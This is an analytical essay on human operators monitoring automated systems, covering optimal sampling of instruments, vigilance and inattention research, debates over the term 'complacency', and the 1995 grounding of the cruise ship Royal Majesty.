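With four looks per window, the best split is about 3.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The operator then misses 8 per cent of all faults, compared with 14 per cent for an even split and 12 per cent for ignoring B completely. Even with the best split, the operator misses about 41 per cent of the faults on B, so an investigator who examined only those on B might well conclude that the operator had been careless.

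| Total looks per window | Best plan (A, B) | Faults missed | Faults missed with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, evenly spaced | 1, 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 2, randomly timed | 2, 0 | 22% | 37% |
| 4, randomly timed | 3.1, 0.9 | 8% | 14% |

Morse derived the same rule for dividing a search among places where the target is more or less likely to be. The searcher should divide the effort so that a little more in any place searched would raise the chance of success by the same amount. Effort in each place helps most at the start and less as the search there continues. The searcher should therefore skip a place so unlikely to hold the target that even the first bit of effort there would help less than the same effort added elsewhere.

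This kind of neglect is optimal only if the aim is to miss as few faults as possible overall. Yu, Karaman and Rus (2013), in *Persistent Monitoring of Events with Stochastic Arrivals at Multiple Stations*, studied how a robot patrolling a cycle of stations can observe events at all of them in a balanced way. To make the worse-watched channel as safe as possible, the operator with one evenly spaced look per window should split the looks evenly, although that misses five times as many faults overall.

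The example also depends on each miss causing a fixed loss. Kawamura describes a related problem in which bamboo plants grow at different rates and a gardener, who can cut one a day, tries to keep the tallest as short as possible. Even the slowest plant needs cutting eventually. A slow leak is more like the bamboo than like the faults on channel B. If the damage keeps growing until somebody notices, ignoring the channel for ever can't be the best plan.

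### How often faults occur

Neither miss formula contains the number of faults. An operator who looks every twenty seconds for a ten-second fault will miss half the faults whether there is one a minute or one a year. What changes is the expected loss, which over any period is the sum over all channels of

number of faults × cost of a miss × probability of a miss.

Rare faults can therefore warrant more looks than common ones. In the example above, if a miss on B did twenty times as much harm as a miss on A, B would account for about two thirds of the possible harm. An operator with only one evenly spaced look per window should then watch B and ignore A.

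The simulated flight shows how automation changes this sum. Sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block of Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment. An automatic system that corrected 87.5 per cent of them left two for the operator to catch, and one that corrected 56.25 per cent left seven. An operator who wanted to catch them all had to look equally often with either system, because the failures were unpredictable and lasted equally long. An operator who looked every ten seconds would look sixty times a block, which is thirty looks for each failure caught with the more reliable system and about nine with the less reliable one.

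Bagheri and Jamieson calculated that the best rate of looking at the gauges was almost the same for both levels of reliability, about once every 4.3 seconds. That result depends heavily on their measure of loss, the percentage of failures missed. Missing both failures in a block with the reliable system therefore counted as much as missing all seven in a block with the unreliable one. If loss were instead the number of failures missed, a 50 per cent miss rate would mean a loss of 1 per block with the reliable system and 3.5 with the unreliable one. The gauges would then matter less relative to the operator's other tasks when the automation was reliable, and the operator could well do best by looking at them less often.

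The model also treats the four gauges as one area that the operator samples with a single look. If each look took in only one gauge, an operator who looked every 4.3 seconds would check each gauge about every 17 seconds. Even if every look at a faulty gauge detected the fault, the operator would then miss about 42 per cent of ten-second faults.

### When even optimal monitoring misses faults

Moray's point, as Bagheri and Jamieson report it, is that even optimal behaviour can miss signals. Under the assumptions used here, with a known fault window and faults that start independently of the looks, this is true if at least one of these conditions holds:

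1. Demand exceeds capacity, so that no schedule puts a look in every fault window.
2. Looks are imperfect, so that the operator can look at a fault without noticing it.
3. Looks come at random times that the operator cannot control, so that some gaps are longer than the fault window.
4. Looking costs more than the misses it prevents.

If none of these holds, the best schedule misses nothing, and a miss does show that the operator monitored less well than they could have. Suppose an operator with no other task rotates through ten gauges, looks at each for one second, always notices a fault that is showing, and has ten seconds to catch each fault. If that operator misses one, they must have left a gauge unchecked for more than ten seconds. They might have had an understandable reason, but they could have avoided the miss within their attention budget.

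Senders and colleagues argued that someone with a single source to watch and no distractions would detect nearly every event on it. With two or more unrelated sources, they concluded, the queue for attention will sometimes make the observer miss an event. This conclusion is too strong for faults that stay visible for a while, because a wait causes a miss only if it lasts longer than the fault is visible. If an operator watches two gauges, each look takes one second and a fault stays visible for ten, the operator can finish looking at one gauge and still have plenty of time to see a fault on the other.

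Random timing only sometimes excuses a missed fault. When faults are independent of the looks, an operator who is free to choose does best to space the looks evenly, because random timing makes misses more likely. But a radio call may arrive just as the operator is about to check a gauge, and the manual task may need attention at awkward moments. The fair comparison is then with the best schedule possible under those interruptions.

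Looking takes effort, so misses can be acceptable even when the operator has time to spare. Suppose a gauge develops a ten-second fault once in every hundred hours. To be sure of catching it, the operator must look every ten seconds, or 36,000 times for each fault. The operator should do this if a miss would be worse than the effort of 36,000 looks, and should never look at the gauge if a miss would be less bad than that. No intermediate rate is better than both, because evenly spaced looks are each equally likely to catch a fault as long as they are at least ten seconds apart.

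When looks are randomly timed, the operator should usually keep adding them until one more would cost as much as the loss it prevents. If the first look prevents an expected loss twenty times its cost, the operator should stop at about three successful looks per window, which leaves a miss probability of 5 per cent.

### Why the sampling theorem gives no guarantee

Sampling at the 2W rate captures the whole signal only if the signal has no frequencies above W. A pointer that wavers slowly for hours and then jumps to a new position breaks this condition when it jumps, because a sudden jump contains much higher frequencies than the normal wavering.

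Suppose the normal bandwidth is 0.05 cycles per second, so the operator looks every ten seconds. A fault pushes the pointer up for four seconds and then disappears. The operator has a 40 per cent chance of looking during those four seconds. In the other 60 per cent of cases, every reading is normal, so a smooth curve drawn through the readings would show no fault.

A slow drift, by contrast, may stay within the assumed bandwidth. Even then, exact reconstruction uses readings from both before and after the moment in question. Someone studying a recording the next day has the later readings, but an operator who has to shut a valve may not be able to wait for them.

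### Faults that depend on the looks

Both formulas rest on the assumption that faults start independently of the looking schedule. Yu and colleagues stated a similar assumption for their patrolling robot, which had statistics on the intervals between events but not the times at which they would occur. Independence is probably close to the truth for a worn bearing or a failed sensor, but not for some other faults.

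Whatever causes a fault may also keep the operator busy, which makes the fault more likely to be missed. Suppose an operator looks at a gauge every ten seconds in calm air and every forty in turbulence, spends equal time in each, and has ten seconds to notice each fault. The operator misses nothing in calm air and 75 per cent of faults in turbulence. If faults were equally likely at all times, the operator would miss 37.5 per cent overall. If turbulence causes faults, so that 80 per cent of them occur there, the figure rises to 60 per cent, even though the operator looks just as often.

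An operator who has just adjusted a valve has reason to expect a change and tends to check the relevant gauge more often for a while, as Bagheri and Jamieson note in discussing earlier work on process control. If faults mostly follow such adjustments, the operator will miss fewer of them than one would predict from the average looking rate.

If a fault and an operator's checks recur at the same interval, the operator can miss the fault every time or see it every time. Suppose a valve sticks for the first five seconds of every minute. An operator who checks it 30 seconds into each minute will never see it stick, while one who checks just as often, but two seconds in, always will. Varying the interval a little would keep the first operator from missing the fault indefinitely.

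An intruder who can watch a guard's rounds may choose when to act. Suppose the intruder needs ten seconds and the guard checks a camera every twenty. The formula for evenly spaced looks gives a 50 per cent chance of a miss, but an intruder who starts just after a check will always succeed. If the guard instead checks at random times, averaging three checks a minute, the intruder cannot predict the next check and succeeds about 61 per cent of the time.

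## Failing to notice a fault while looking at it

A guard may check the camera while the intruder is in view and still not notice. The chance of noticing a visible fault in one look, q, depends on what else the person is doing, how long they have been watching, and how often they expect to find a fault. Extra looks may not make up for a low q, because whatever makes a person miss a fault in one look can also make them miss it in the next.

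### Eyes on one thing, attention on another

Psychologists use "inattentional blindness" to mean failing to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules and put a picture of a gorilla, many times the size of a nodule, in the last scan. Twenty did not notice it, although an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

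The rate at which the radiologists missed the gorilla is a poor estimate of how often operators miss a fault on a gauge they are checking. The radiologists weren't looking for a gorilla, whereas an operator who checks a gauge is looking for the kind of fault that might be there.

In the usual layout of the NASA flight task, an operator who misses a gauge fault may have been looking at the drifting target instead. In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation* (1997), Duley, Westerman and colleagues laid the gauges over the target, which put both in central vision. People were still worse at detecting gauge faults when the gauges were automated, so the distance between the displays can't fully explain the effect of automation. Overlapping displays may be harder to read, but that would be true with or without automation.

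### Checking every value and accepting the wrong answer

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid suggested a diagnosis, and the student could check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to always check its diagnoses.

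At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of the 88 students followed it. Six had not checked all the values they needed. The other five had checked every value needed to reject the diagnosis, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. The fifth remembered the contradictory readings correctly but could give no clear reason for accepting the diagnosis.

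Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had similar gaps in memory. This suggests that the students who checked everything and still went wrong had not taken in the readings. However, the evidence is weakened because the students were questioned after they had made their decision. A student who has just rejected a diagnosis because the nitrogen flow was low has good reason to remember the low flow, while one who has accepted the diagnosis may recall a reading that fits it. It is also hard to say how common the problem is, because only five students checked everything and still went wrong.

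Half the students had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. Two of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The students who had seen it fail also checked more of the readings, so closer attention to each reading may not explain the difference.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, radar operators became less likely to detect a signal the longer they had been on watch. Norman Mackworth reproduced this in the laboratory with his clock test, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, people watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small jumps, one a second. Twelve times in each half-hour it made a double jump, and they had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour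 and 26 to 28 per cent in each later half-hour.

This fall in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement. The people in the clock test had one channel to watch and no other task, so competition between channels can't explain their misses. The test recorded only key presses, not eye movements, so it can't rule out that some people looked away. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) reports that the wartime decrement was greatest when signals were brief, faint, simple and rare.

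Researchers disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. The older explanation, underload, is that watching for rare signals demands so little that people lose alertness. In support, Gawron lists findings that caffeine, nicotine and loud noise reduce the decrement, and that people perform better under the threat of an electric shock. But performance declines more in newly trained operators than in experienced ones, even though the new operators seem more alert and better motivated. Their training may be partly responsible, because it packs many signals into a short time and leads them to expect the same on a real watch. Performance declined less in trainees who practised with rarer signals.

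A related explanation is that repetition makes people "mindless", so they fall into a routine and stop putting effort into the task. The opposite view is that watching is hard work and people run short of the mental resources it needs.

In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) compared these last two explanations. Their 64 students spent 50 minutes inspecting images of electronic parts, each shown for a fifth of a second. One part in twenty was damaged, with one dot slightly too far from the centre. Half the students pressed a key only for damaged parts. The other half pressed it only for good parts, a routine that earlier researchers had designed to encourage mindlessness. If people had stopped making an effort, this second group should have found the work less demanding.

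Detection fell over time in both groups. Both rated the workload near the top of the scale, far above the rating other students gave to sorting playing cards. Grier and colleagues concluded that the decline comes from sustained effort.

The ratings are inconclusive. Students gave them only once, at the end, so they can't show whether effort fell during the task, and watching something dull may feel like hard work. On a separate questionnaire, the students who had inspected parts scored lower than the card sorters for engagement, a measure of alertness and effort. That result fits underload at least as well, although the card sorters had worked for only four minutes.

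People may also report fewer signals because they have become more reluctant to respond, rather than less able to see them. If so, they should raise fewer false alarms too. Grier and colleagues found no significant change in false alarms over the 50 minutes, which suggests a real loss of ability. But students who pressed for damaged parts gave false alarms only about 3 per cent of the time, so their rate could not have fallen much.

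Gawron concluded that research had not clearly distinguished between the competing theories, and newer work has not settled the dispute. One recent account holds that people's capacity for attention stays the same but they lose control over it, so more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. Sharpe and colleagues doubt that better mental strategies can make up for this. They suggest that biology may set a fixed limit on sustained attention, but call this an open question. They cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work in which performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes. They also note that caffeine and the wakefulness drug modafinil reduce the decline but do not eliminate it, so low alertness may be only part of the cause.

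Whatever the cause, a designer who measures q in the first few minutes of a shift will probably overestimate it for the rest.

### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

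Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were mistaken key presses. Someone who has pressed the "no" key dozens of times in a row may press it again just as they spot the tool. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people the same chance with more complicated luggage images, and the effect remained.

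Trained professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted test cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

Signal detection theory, which Gawron reviews, offers one explanation. The evidence in a single look is often ambiguous, so the observer needs a threshold for reporting a fault. The threshold, β, is how many times more likely the evidence must be with a fault present than with none. Its best value is

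β = (P(no fault) / P(fault)) × (V(correct rejection) + C(false alarm)) / (V(hit) + C(miss)),

where P is a probability, V a value and C a cost. If all the values and costs are equal, β is 1 when half the looks fall on a fault and 99 when one in a hundred does.

Suppose the evidence from normal and faulty gauges follows two bell curves of the same width, with centres three standard deviations apart. At a β of 1, the observer misses 7 per cent of the faults they look at and raises a false alarm on 7 per cent of normal readings. At a β of 99, they miss 51 per cent and raise false alarms on about 0.1 per cent. When only one look in a hundred falls on a fault, the stricter threshold cuts the overall error rate from 6.7 to 0.6 per cent. An observer who makes the best possible use of the evidence can therefore still miss half the faults they look at.

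The stricter threshold is best only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If hits and misses mattered 99 times as much as correct rejections and false alarms, the best β would be 1 again, even for faults this rare. Rarity can also lower q in a less defensible way. When tools were rare, the volunteers in the luggage study gave up sooner on images without one, so they may have searched each image too briefly to find a tool that was there.

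In the simulated flight, ten-second faults that the automation fails to correct are present about 3 per cent of the time if two occur in ten minutes, and about 12 per cent if seven occur. If rarity affects gauge reading as it affects luggage searches, more reliable automation will lower q. The drop may well be smaller, though, because a gauge is simpler to check than a full bag.

### Airline pilots and mind wandering

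Airlines assign one pilot to fly and the other to monitor. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, observed sixteen Boeing 747 pilots monitoring in a full-motion simulator. The pilots had to make a spoken callout as the aircraft approached each assigned altitude. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, yet they missed 35 of 142 callouts (25 per cent), and only one pilot made all nine callouts.

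The pilots did not get worse at monitoring over time, but each flight segment lasted only about sixteen minutes and other duties kept interrupting them. Those duties also led pilots to miss more callouts. They made 82 per cent of callouts when they were only monitoring, and 42 per cent when they were talking or operating equipment as the callout fell due.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. In 36 per cent of their answers, the pilots said their thoughts had wandered from the flight. The monitoring role itself seemed to encourage mind-wandering. When the automation was at its highest level, both pilots were mainly watching it, but those in the monitoring role reported wandering thoughts in 41 per cent of their answers, compared with 21 per cent for those in the flying role.

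Mind wandering went with missed callouts during arrivals but not during approaches. During arrivals, when one altitude followed another without a break, pilots made 91 per cent of callouts if their next answer was on task and 68 per cent if it was off task. During approaches, they made 70 per cent if it was on task and 92 per cent if it was off task. Approaches had gaps in which no callout was coming, and 32 of the 38 off-task thoughts fell in those gaps, so the pilots may have been choosing safe moments to let their minds wander. The approach figures rest on few cases, since only 13 of the callouts came before an off-task answer.

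Casner and Schooler recorded callouts but not eye movements. A pilot who missed a callout may not have looked at the altimeter, may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have read it correctly and forgotten to speak. The 25 per cent figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often pilots looked at the altimeter without taking in the reading.

### Why the looking rate is not enough

Eye movements show where a person looked but not what they took in. A target number of looks per second doesn't account for how likely each look is to catch a fault. Suppose two operators each watch ten gauges with ten-second fault windows. One spends a second on each gauge and notices a visible fault 90 per cent of the time. The other spends half a second on each and notices 60 per cent of the time, but looks at each gauge twice in every window. If the two looks are independent, the first operator misses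 10 per cent of faults and the second misses 16 per cent, despite looking twice as often.

The best way to divide looks between gauges also depends on q. Suppose faults are equally common on two gauges and the operator looks at random times. A look at a faulty gauge reveals the fault 90 per cent of the time on the clear gauge and 30 per cent of the time on the obscure one. With only one look per window, the operator does best to ignore the obscure gauge. With six, the obscure gauge should get about 3.6 of them. A calculation that assumed perfect looks would give an even split in both cases. The even split does only modestly worse here, missing 75 per cent of faults instead of 70 with one look, and 24 per cent instead of 23 with six.

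Wrongly assuming that repeated looks are independent can cause a much larger error. If each look has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching a fault, four looks in a window leave only 0.2 per cent of faults unnoticed. But if the operator recognises 80 per cent of faults at once and never recognises the rest, four looks still leave 20 per cent unnoticed. For example, a student who reads a low nitrogen flow as normal may do so again on the next check.

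Studies that compare how often people look with a calculated optimum can show whether they looked often enough, but not whether they were paying attention when they looked. When an operator misses a single fault and eye-movement records show that they never looked at the gauge, that usually explains the miss. If they did look, the fault may have been too faint to see, they may have judged the reading to be normal, or they may have been thinking about something else.

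## Complacency and the inference from a missed fault

Accident investigators rarely have eye-movement records. They usually know that a fault occurred, that nobody acted on it in time, and what the operator remembers. Many have explained the miss by calling the operator complacent.

### From incident reports to experiments

The term "complacency" came into human factors from aviation. In 1976 NASA began to collect confidential incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the analysts who coded them used complacency as one of their categories. The NASA definition, which Bagheri and Jamieson repeat in *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*, describes a self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a behavior, which don't always occur together. For example,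 a pilot can be pleased with an autopilot and still check it, or distrust it but be too busy to look.

Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, asked in the title of a 1981 seminar paper whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a passage from the paper that attributes complacency to "the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience and training. The passage lists hurried checklists, poor monitoring of instruments, shortcuts and bad judgement among the effects. This list is so broad that almost any lapse by an experienced crew could count as complacency.

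Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied complacency in the laboratory in 1993. They mainly measured how many automation failures people detected, and treated poor detection with steady, highly reliable automation as a sign of complacency. This gave researchers something to measure, but it also made it easy to reason in a circle, explaining a missed fault by complacency and then citing the missed fault as evidence of complacency.

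### Moray's argument

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this inference in 2000, and Moray returned to it in a short paper in 2003. Their argument has five steps:

1. Attention is limited, so an operator cannot watch every channel all the time.
2. The best allocation of attention gives few looks to a channel that rarely fails.
3. An operator who follows the best allocation will therefore sometimes miss a fault on that channel.
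4. Complacency means looking at a channel less often than the best allocation requires.
5. A missed fault alone therefore does not show that the operator was complacent.

Moray named three ways of monitoring a channel. Monitoring is complacent if the operator looks less often than is optimal, sceptical if the operator looks more often, and eutactic if the operator looks at the optimal rate. "Eutactic" comes from the Greek for good order. Bagheri and Jamieson print it as "eutectic", which is a term from metallurgy. Nobody matches a calculated rate exactly, so a researcher has to decide how far from the optimal rate an operator can be and still count as eutactic.

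"Complacent" and "sceptical" describe how someone monitors one channel, not what kind of person they are. If the optimum uses all the available looks, an operator who also uses them all and looks too rarely at one channel must look too often at another. By the 2W standard, the students who watched Senders's six dials were complacent about the two fastest and sceptical about the other four.

Moray's definition also leaves out self-satisfaction. An operator is complacent about a gauge if they look at it too rarely, and not otherwise, whether they feel frightened or smug. This is an odd use of an everyday word, but it lets a researcher check whether an operator was complacent by comparing eye-tracking data with a calculated optimum.

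### Do the steps hold?

The physiology of the eye supports the first step well, but the argument works only if the limit matters in the case at hand. Some operators have enough time for every channel, so an investigator has to establish for each accident whether the operator was short of time.

The second step is too simple, because a channel that rarely fails may still need many looks if a miss there would cause enough loss. The step should refer to channels where extra looks would prevent little loss. With that change, the rest of the argument still holds.

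A run of successes is limited evidence that a channel rarely fails. Suppose an automatic system fails to correct a malfunction with probability p, independently each time. The chance that an operator sees it correct n malfunctions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3 per cent, the chance of 100 successes in a row is about one in twenty. An operator who stops checking after such a run is assuming more than the evidence supports, which fits the "unjustified assumption" in NASA's definition.

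An experimenter who calculates how often an operator should look usually knows the true failure rate, while the operator has to learn it. If a run with unusually few failures leads the operator to underestimate that rate, the operator may reasonably look less often than the calculated optimum. A fair standard has to use what the operator could have known at the time.

The third step holds only if some misses are unavoidable or not worth preventing, for example because there is too little time to cover every fault window.

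The fourth step is a definition, so it should be judged by its usefulness. Unlike the older usage, it separates what an operator did from how things turned out. However, it is based on how often the operator looks, regardless of what the operator learns from looking. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, the students who checked every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis would not count as complacent, although something had clearly gone wrong with their checking.

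The conclusion that a missed fault does not show complacency follows if "show" means "prove". If a person who is not complacent can miss a fault, a miss cannot prove complacency, though it may still be evidence of it.

### When nobody can calculate the optimum

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and objected to the standard that Moray's argument seemed to require. People can seldom compute the bandwidth of signals outside the laboratory. An experimenter who builds a dial's movement from sine waves knows its highest frequency, but nobody can give a useful one for a list of alarms or an autopilot's mode display. The sampling theorem also doesn't account for the time and effort of looking or the value of what the operator sees.

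These objections are strong reasons not to use the 2W rule as a standard. They weaken Moray's argument less, because it depends on there being a best allocation but not on the 2W rule providing it. Carbonell and Sheridan both took losses into account, and Bagheri and Jamieson found an optimum for the NASA flight task from measured performance, without using a bandwidth.

Standards based on loss also depend on unknown quantities. In the simplified version of Sheridan's model, the best interval between looks is √(2c/k) seconds, where c is the cost of a look and k is how fast losses build up as the last reading ages. An operator who looks once a minute is eutactic if c/k is 1,800, but badly complacent if c/k is 50, because the best interval is then ten seconds. An investigator who can choose the costs after an accident can therefore reach either verdict.

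Without an optimum for how often to look, nobody can say whether the operator looked often enough. Moray's point about misses still holds, because it requires only that a good monitor could have missed the fault.

Researchers can still compare looking rates. If people look at a gauge half as often once it is automated, their behaviour has changed, though the best rate may have fallen too. An investigator can also check whether an operator followed written procedures, but a set of procedures can require more looks than anyone has time for. In extreme cases, a rough estimate of the trade-offs may be enough to show that the operator looked too rarely, because every plausible optimum would require more looks.

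Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded in their review that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. But even someone monitoring well would have to look at the automated task less often under those conditions. Poor detection under a heavy load therefore fits both complacency and good monitoring with limited attention. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know where people looked and how often they should have looked there.

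### Is complacency a folk model?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader attack in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), using complacency as an example. By a folk model they meant an everyday notion that people treat as a scientific explanation. Such a model replaces one large label with another instead of breaking the first into parts. No observation can refute it, and people apply it to situations it was never meant for.

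In a 2012 paper described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones noted that researchers had defined complacency in terms of boredom, overconfidence, contentment, trust and several other things, with little agreement on what it is.

The label has also spread far beyond monitoring. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, at 75 per cent. In one near miss, close to Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back from a job without incident beside a line open to trains, and assumed it would be safe to do so again after lunch. All of them agreed that complacency was a factor. Their mistake was to go without protection, which has little to do with how often they monitored anything.

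Moray's definition avoids much of this criticism because it compares how often an operator looks at a gauge with an optimal rate, so observation can refute a claim of complacency. An eye tracker might show that an operator who missed a fault had looked at the gauge as often as the optimum required. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended related ideas in a similar way in 2008, arguing that researchers can measure trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) and use them to predict performance.

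Farrell and Lewandowsky's *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a network of simple connected units that reproduces the basic effect found in experiments, along with the effects of varying the automation's reliability, making the task more complex, and handing control back to the operator from time to time. This suggests that the pattern is regular and may have a fairly simple cause. It doesn't show that "complacency" is a good name for the pattern, since a network can produce it without feeling self-satisfied.

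The replies therefore defend "complacency" as a name for a measurable pattern of behaviour. They give little support to its use in many accident reports, where nobody has measured how often the operator looked at the instruments or set a standard for how often they should have looked.

### How much a miss proves

A miss can be evidence of negligence without proving it. If an optimal monitor misses 20 per cent of the faults on a channel and a negligent one misses 60 per cent, the negligent monitor is three times as likely to miss any given fault, so one miss favours negligence by 3 to 1.

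Most missed faults can come from operators who were not negligent, even when negligent operators are more likely to miss one. Suppose 100 operators each face one fault, and ten of the operators are negligent. If the negligent operators miss six faults and the other 90, who monitor as well as possible, miss 18, then an investigator who blamed every operator who missed a fault would be wrong three quarters of the time.

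A longer record gives much stronger evidence. Each further miss triples the odds of negligence, and each fault caught halves them, because the negligent monitor catches 40 per cent and the optimal one 80 per cent. Seven misses in ten independent faults favour negligence by

3⁷ × (1/2)³ = 2,187/8 ≈ 273 to 1.

The last column of the table assumes, as before, that one operator in ten is negligent.

| Record | What the record favours | Chance that the operator is negligent |
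|---|---|---|
| 1 miss in 1 fault | Negligence, 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 2 misses in 10 | Optimal monitoring, 28 to 1 | 0.4% |
| 4 misses in 10 | Negligence, 1.3 to 1 | 12% |
| 5 misses in 10 | Negligence, 7.6 to 1 | 46% |
| 7 misses in 10 | Negligence, 273 to 1 | 97% |

Investigators seldom have a record of both the faults an operator caught and the ones they missed. An investigation starts because somebody missed a fault, and the faults that the same person caught may have left no trace. Seven misses are a 70% miss rate if the operator caught three other faults, but only about 2% if the operator caught three hundred.

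The calculation also requires each fault to be a separate test. If all seven occurred during one radio emergency that kept the operator away from the gauges, they may be little better evidence than a single miss.

Even a long record of independent misses can't show why the operator missed the faults. A careful operator whose display hides most faults might miss 60 per cent of them, the same rate as the negligent operator. Seven misses in ten are then equally likely from either, and another hundred faults wouldn't distinguish them. The record shows that something is wrong with detection, but to find the cause, the investigator has to examine the display, the workload and the operator's eye movements.

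### What a perfect record proves

An operator who catches every fault may have been lucky. The negligent monitor in the example catches a single fault 40 per cent of the time and three in a row about 6 per cent of the time. On a channel that hardly ever fails, an operator may go a year without missing a fault because none occurred.

The operator may also have looked too often. A sceptical monitor who checks the gauge often enough to miss only 2 per cent of faults has an 82 per cent chance of catching ten in a row, compared with 11 per cent for the optimal monitor. Ten catches out of ten therefore favour scepticism over optimal monitoring by nearly 8 to 1.

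The extra looks may come from spare time, but they may also come from channels where they would have prevented more harm. A manager who rewards perfect records on one gauge could end up rewarding people who neglect the others.

### The *Royal Majesty*

The faults described so far lasted seconds. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. It was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the navigation error to a cable that had come loose the day before.

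The cable connected the satellite navigation (GPS) receiver to its antenna. The signal first dropped out 52 minutes after departure, and within another twenty minutes it was lost permanently. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and compass heading. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship to the west. The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed two small codes, SOL for no valid satellite position and DR for dead reckoning. The codes stayed on the screen for the remaining 33 hours of the voyage.

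The timing of looks can't explain this miss. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour from the coordinates on the receiver, so they looked at the receiver about 33 times during the 33-hour fault. They knew what the codes meant, but all the watch officers testified that they had not seen them on their watches. The NTSB concluded that the officers had apparently read the coordinates without attending to the rest of the display.

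If each reading had given an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing the codes, the chance of missing them 33 times would have been about 3 per cent. At 20 per cent, it would have been less than one in a thousand. Either the codes were extraordinarily hard to notice or, more plausibly, whatever made an officer overlook them at one reading was still present at the next.

The officers had learned from experience to expect a much clearer warning. The GPS signal had failed before, usually for a few minutes. On those occasions the radar map jumped about, and the autopilot generally sounded a loud alarm because the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own estimate by more than 200 metres. This time the GPS receiver was calculating its position from the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot. The two positions agreed almost exactly, so the map moved smoothly and the alarm did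 not sound.

Looking at the map more often could not have revealed the error. The officers and the master, who often came to the bridge, could compare the map with a receiver and a chart, but all three sources relied on the same GPS estimate. The evidence that the ship was off course came from elsewhere.

| Source | What it could have revealed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | It had no valid satellite position | Officers copied the coordinates and missed the codes |
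| Radar map and chart | Nothing, since both used the GPS estimate | Officers and master relied on them |
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system | The ship's true position | Officers treated it mainly as a backup |
| Depth sounder | Water far shallower than expected | The alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero |
| Lookouts | Lights and broken water in the wrong place | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |

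In Moray's sense, the officers were probably not complacent about the GPS receiver. An hourly look was often enough for an error that grew by about half a mile an hour, and the problem was what they noticed when they looked. Their use of Loran-C is much harder to defend. The second officer said he did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer said he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. But if the drift was roughly steady, the ship was already about 14 miles west of the GPS position. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two.

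The officers should have made the comparison, and we can see this without calculating an exact optimum. One-minute comparisons every hour would take 41 minutes over the normal 41-hour voyage. If an officer's time is worth a dollar a minute (an invented figure), those checks are worth making even if they prevent only one $7 million grounding in 170,000 voyages. The ship was crossing open ocean in good weather with the autopilot steering, so the officers could probably have spared a minute an hour.

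The last few hours involved a different kind of failure. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the time and place he expected one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. The second officer took over at 20:00, and soon after 20:30 the lookouts told him about high red lights off the port side. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. A few minutes after the master's last visit to the bridge, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer had information that something was wrong but did not act on it, so checking the instruments more often might not have helped him.

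### The operator or the design

In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki raise a practical objection to calling behaviour complacent, arguing that this blames the operator for something that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

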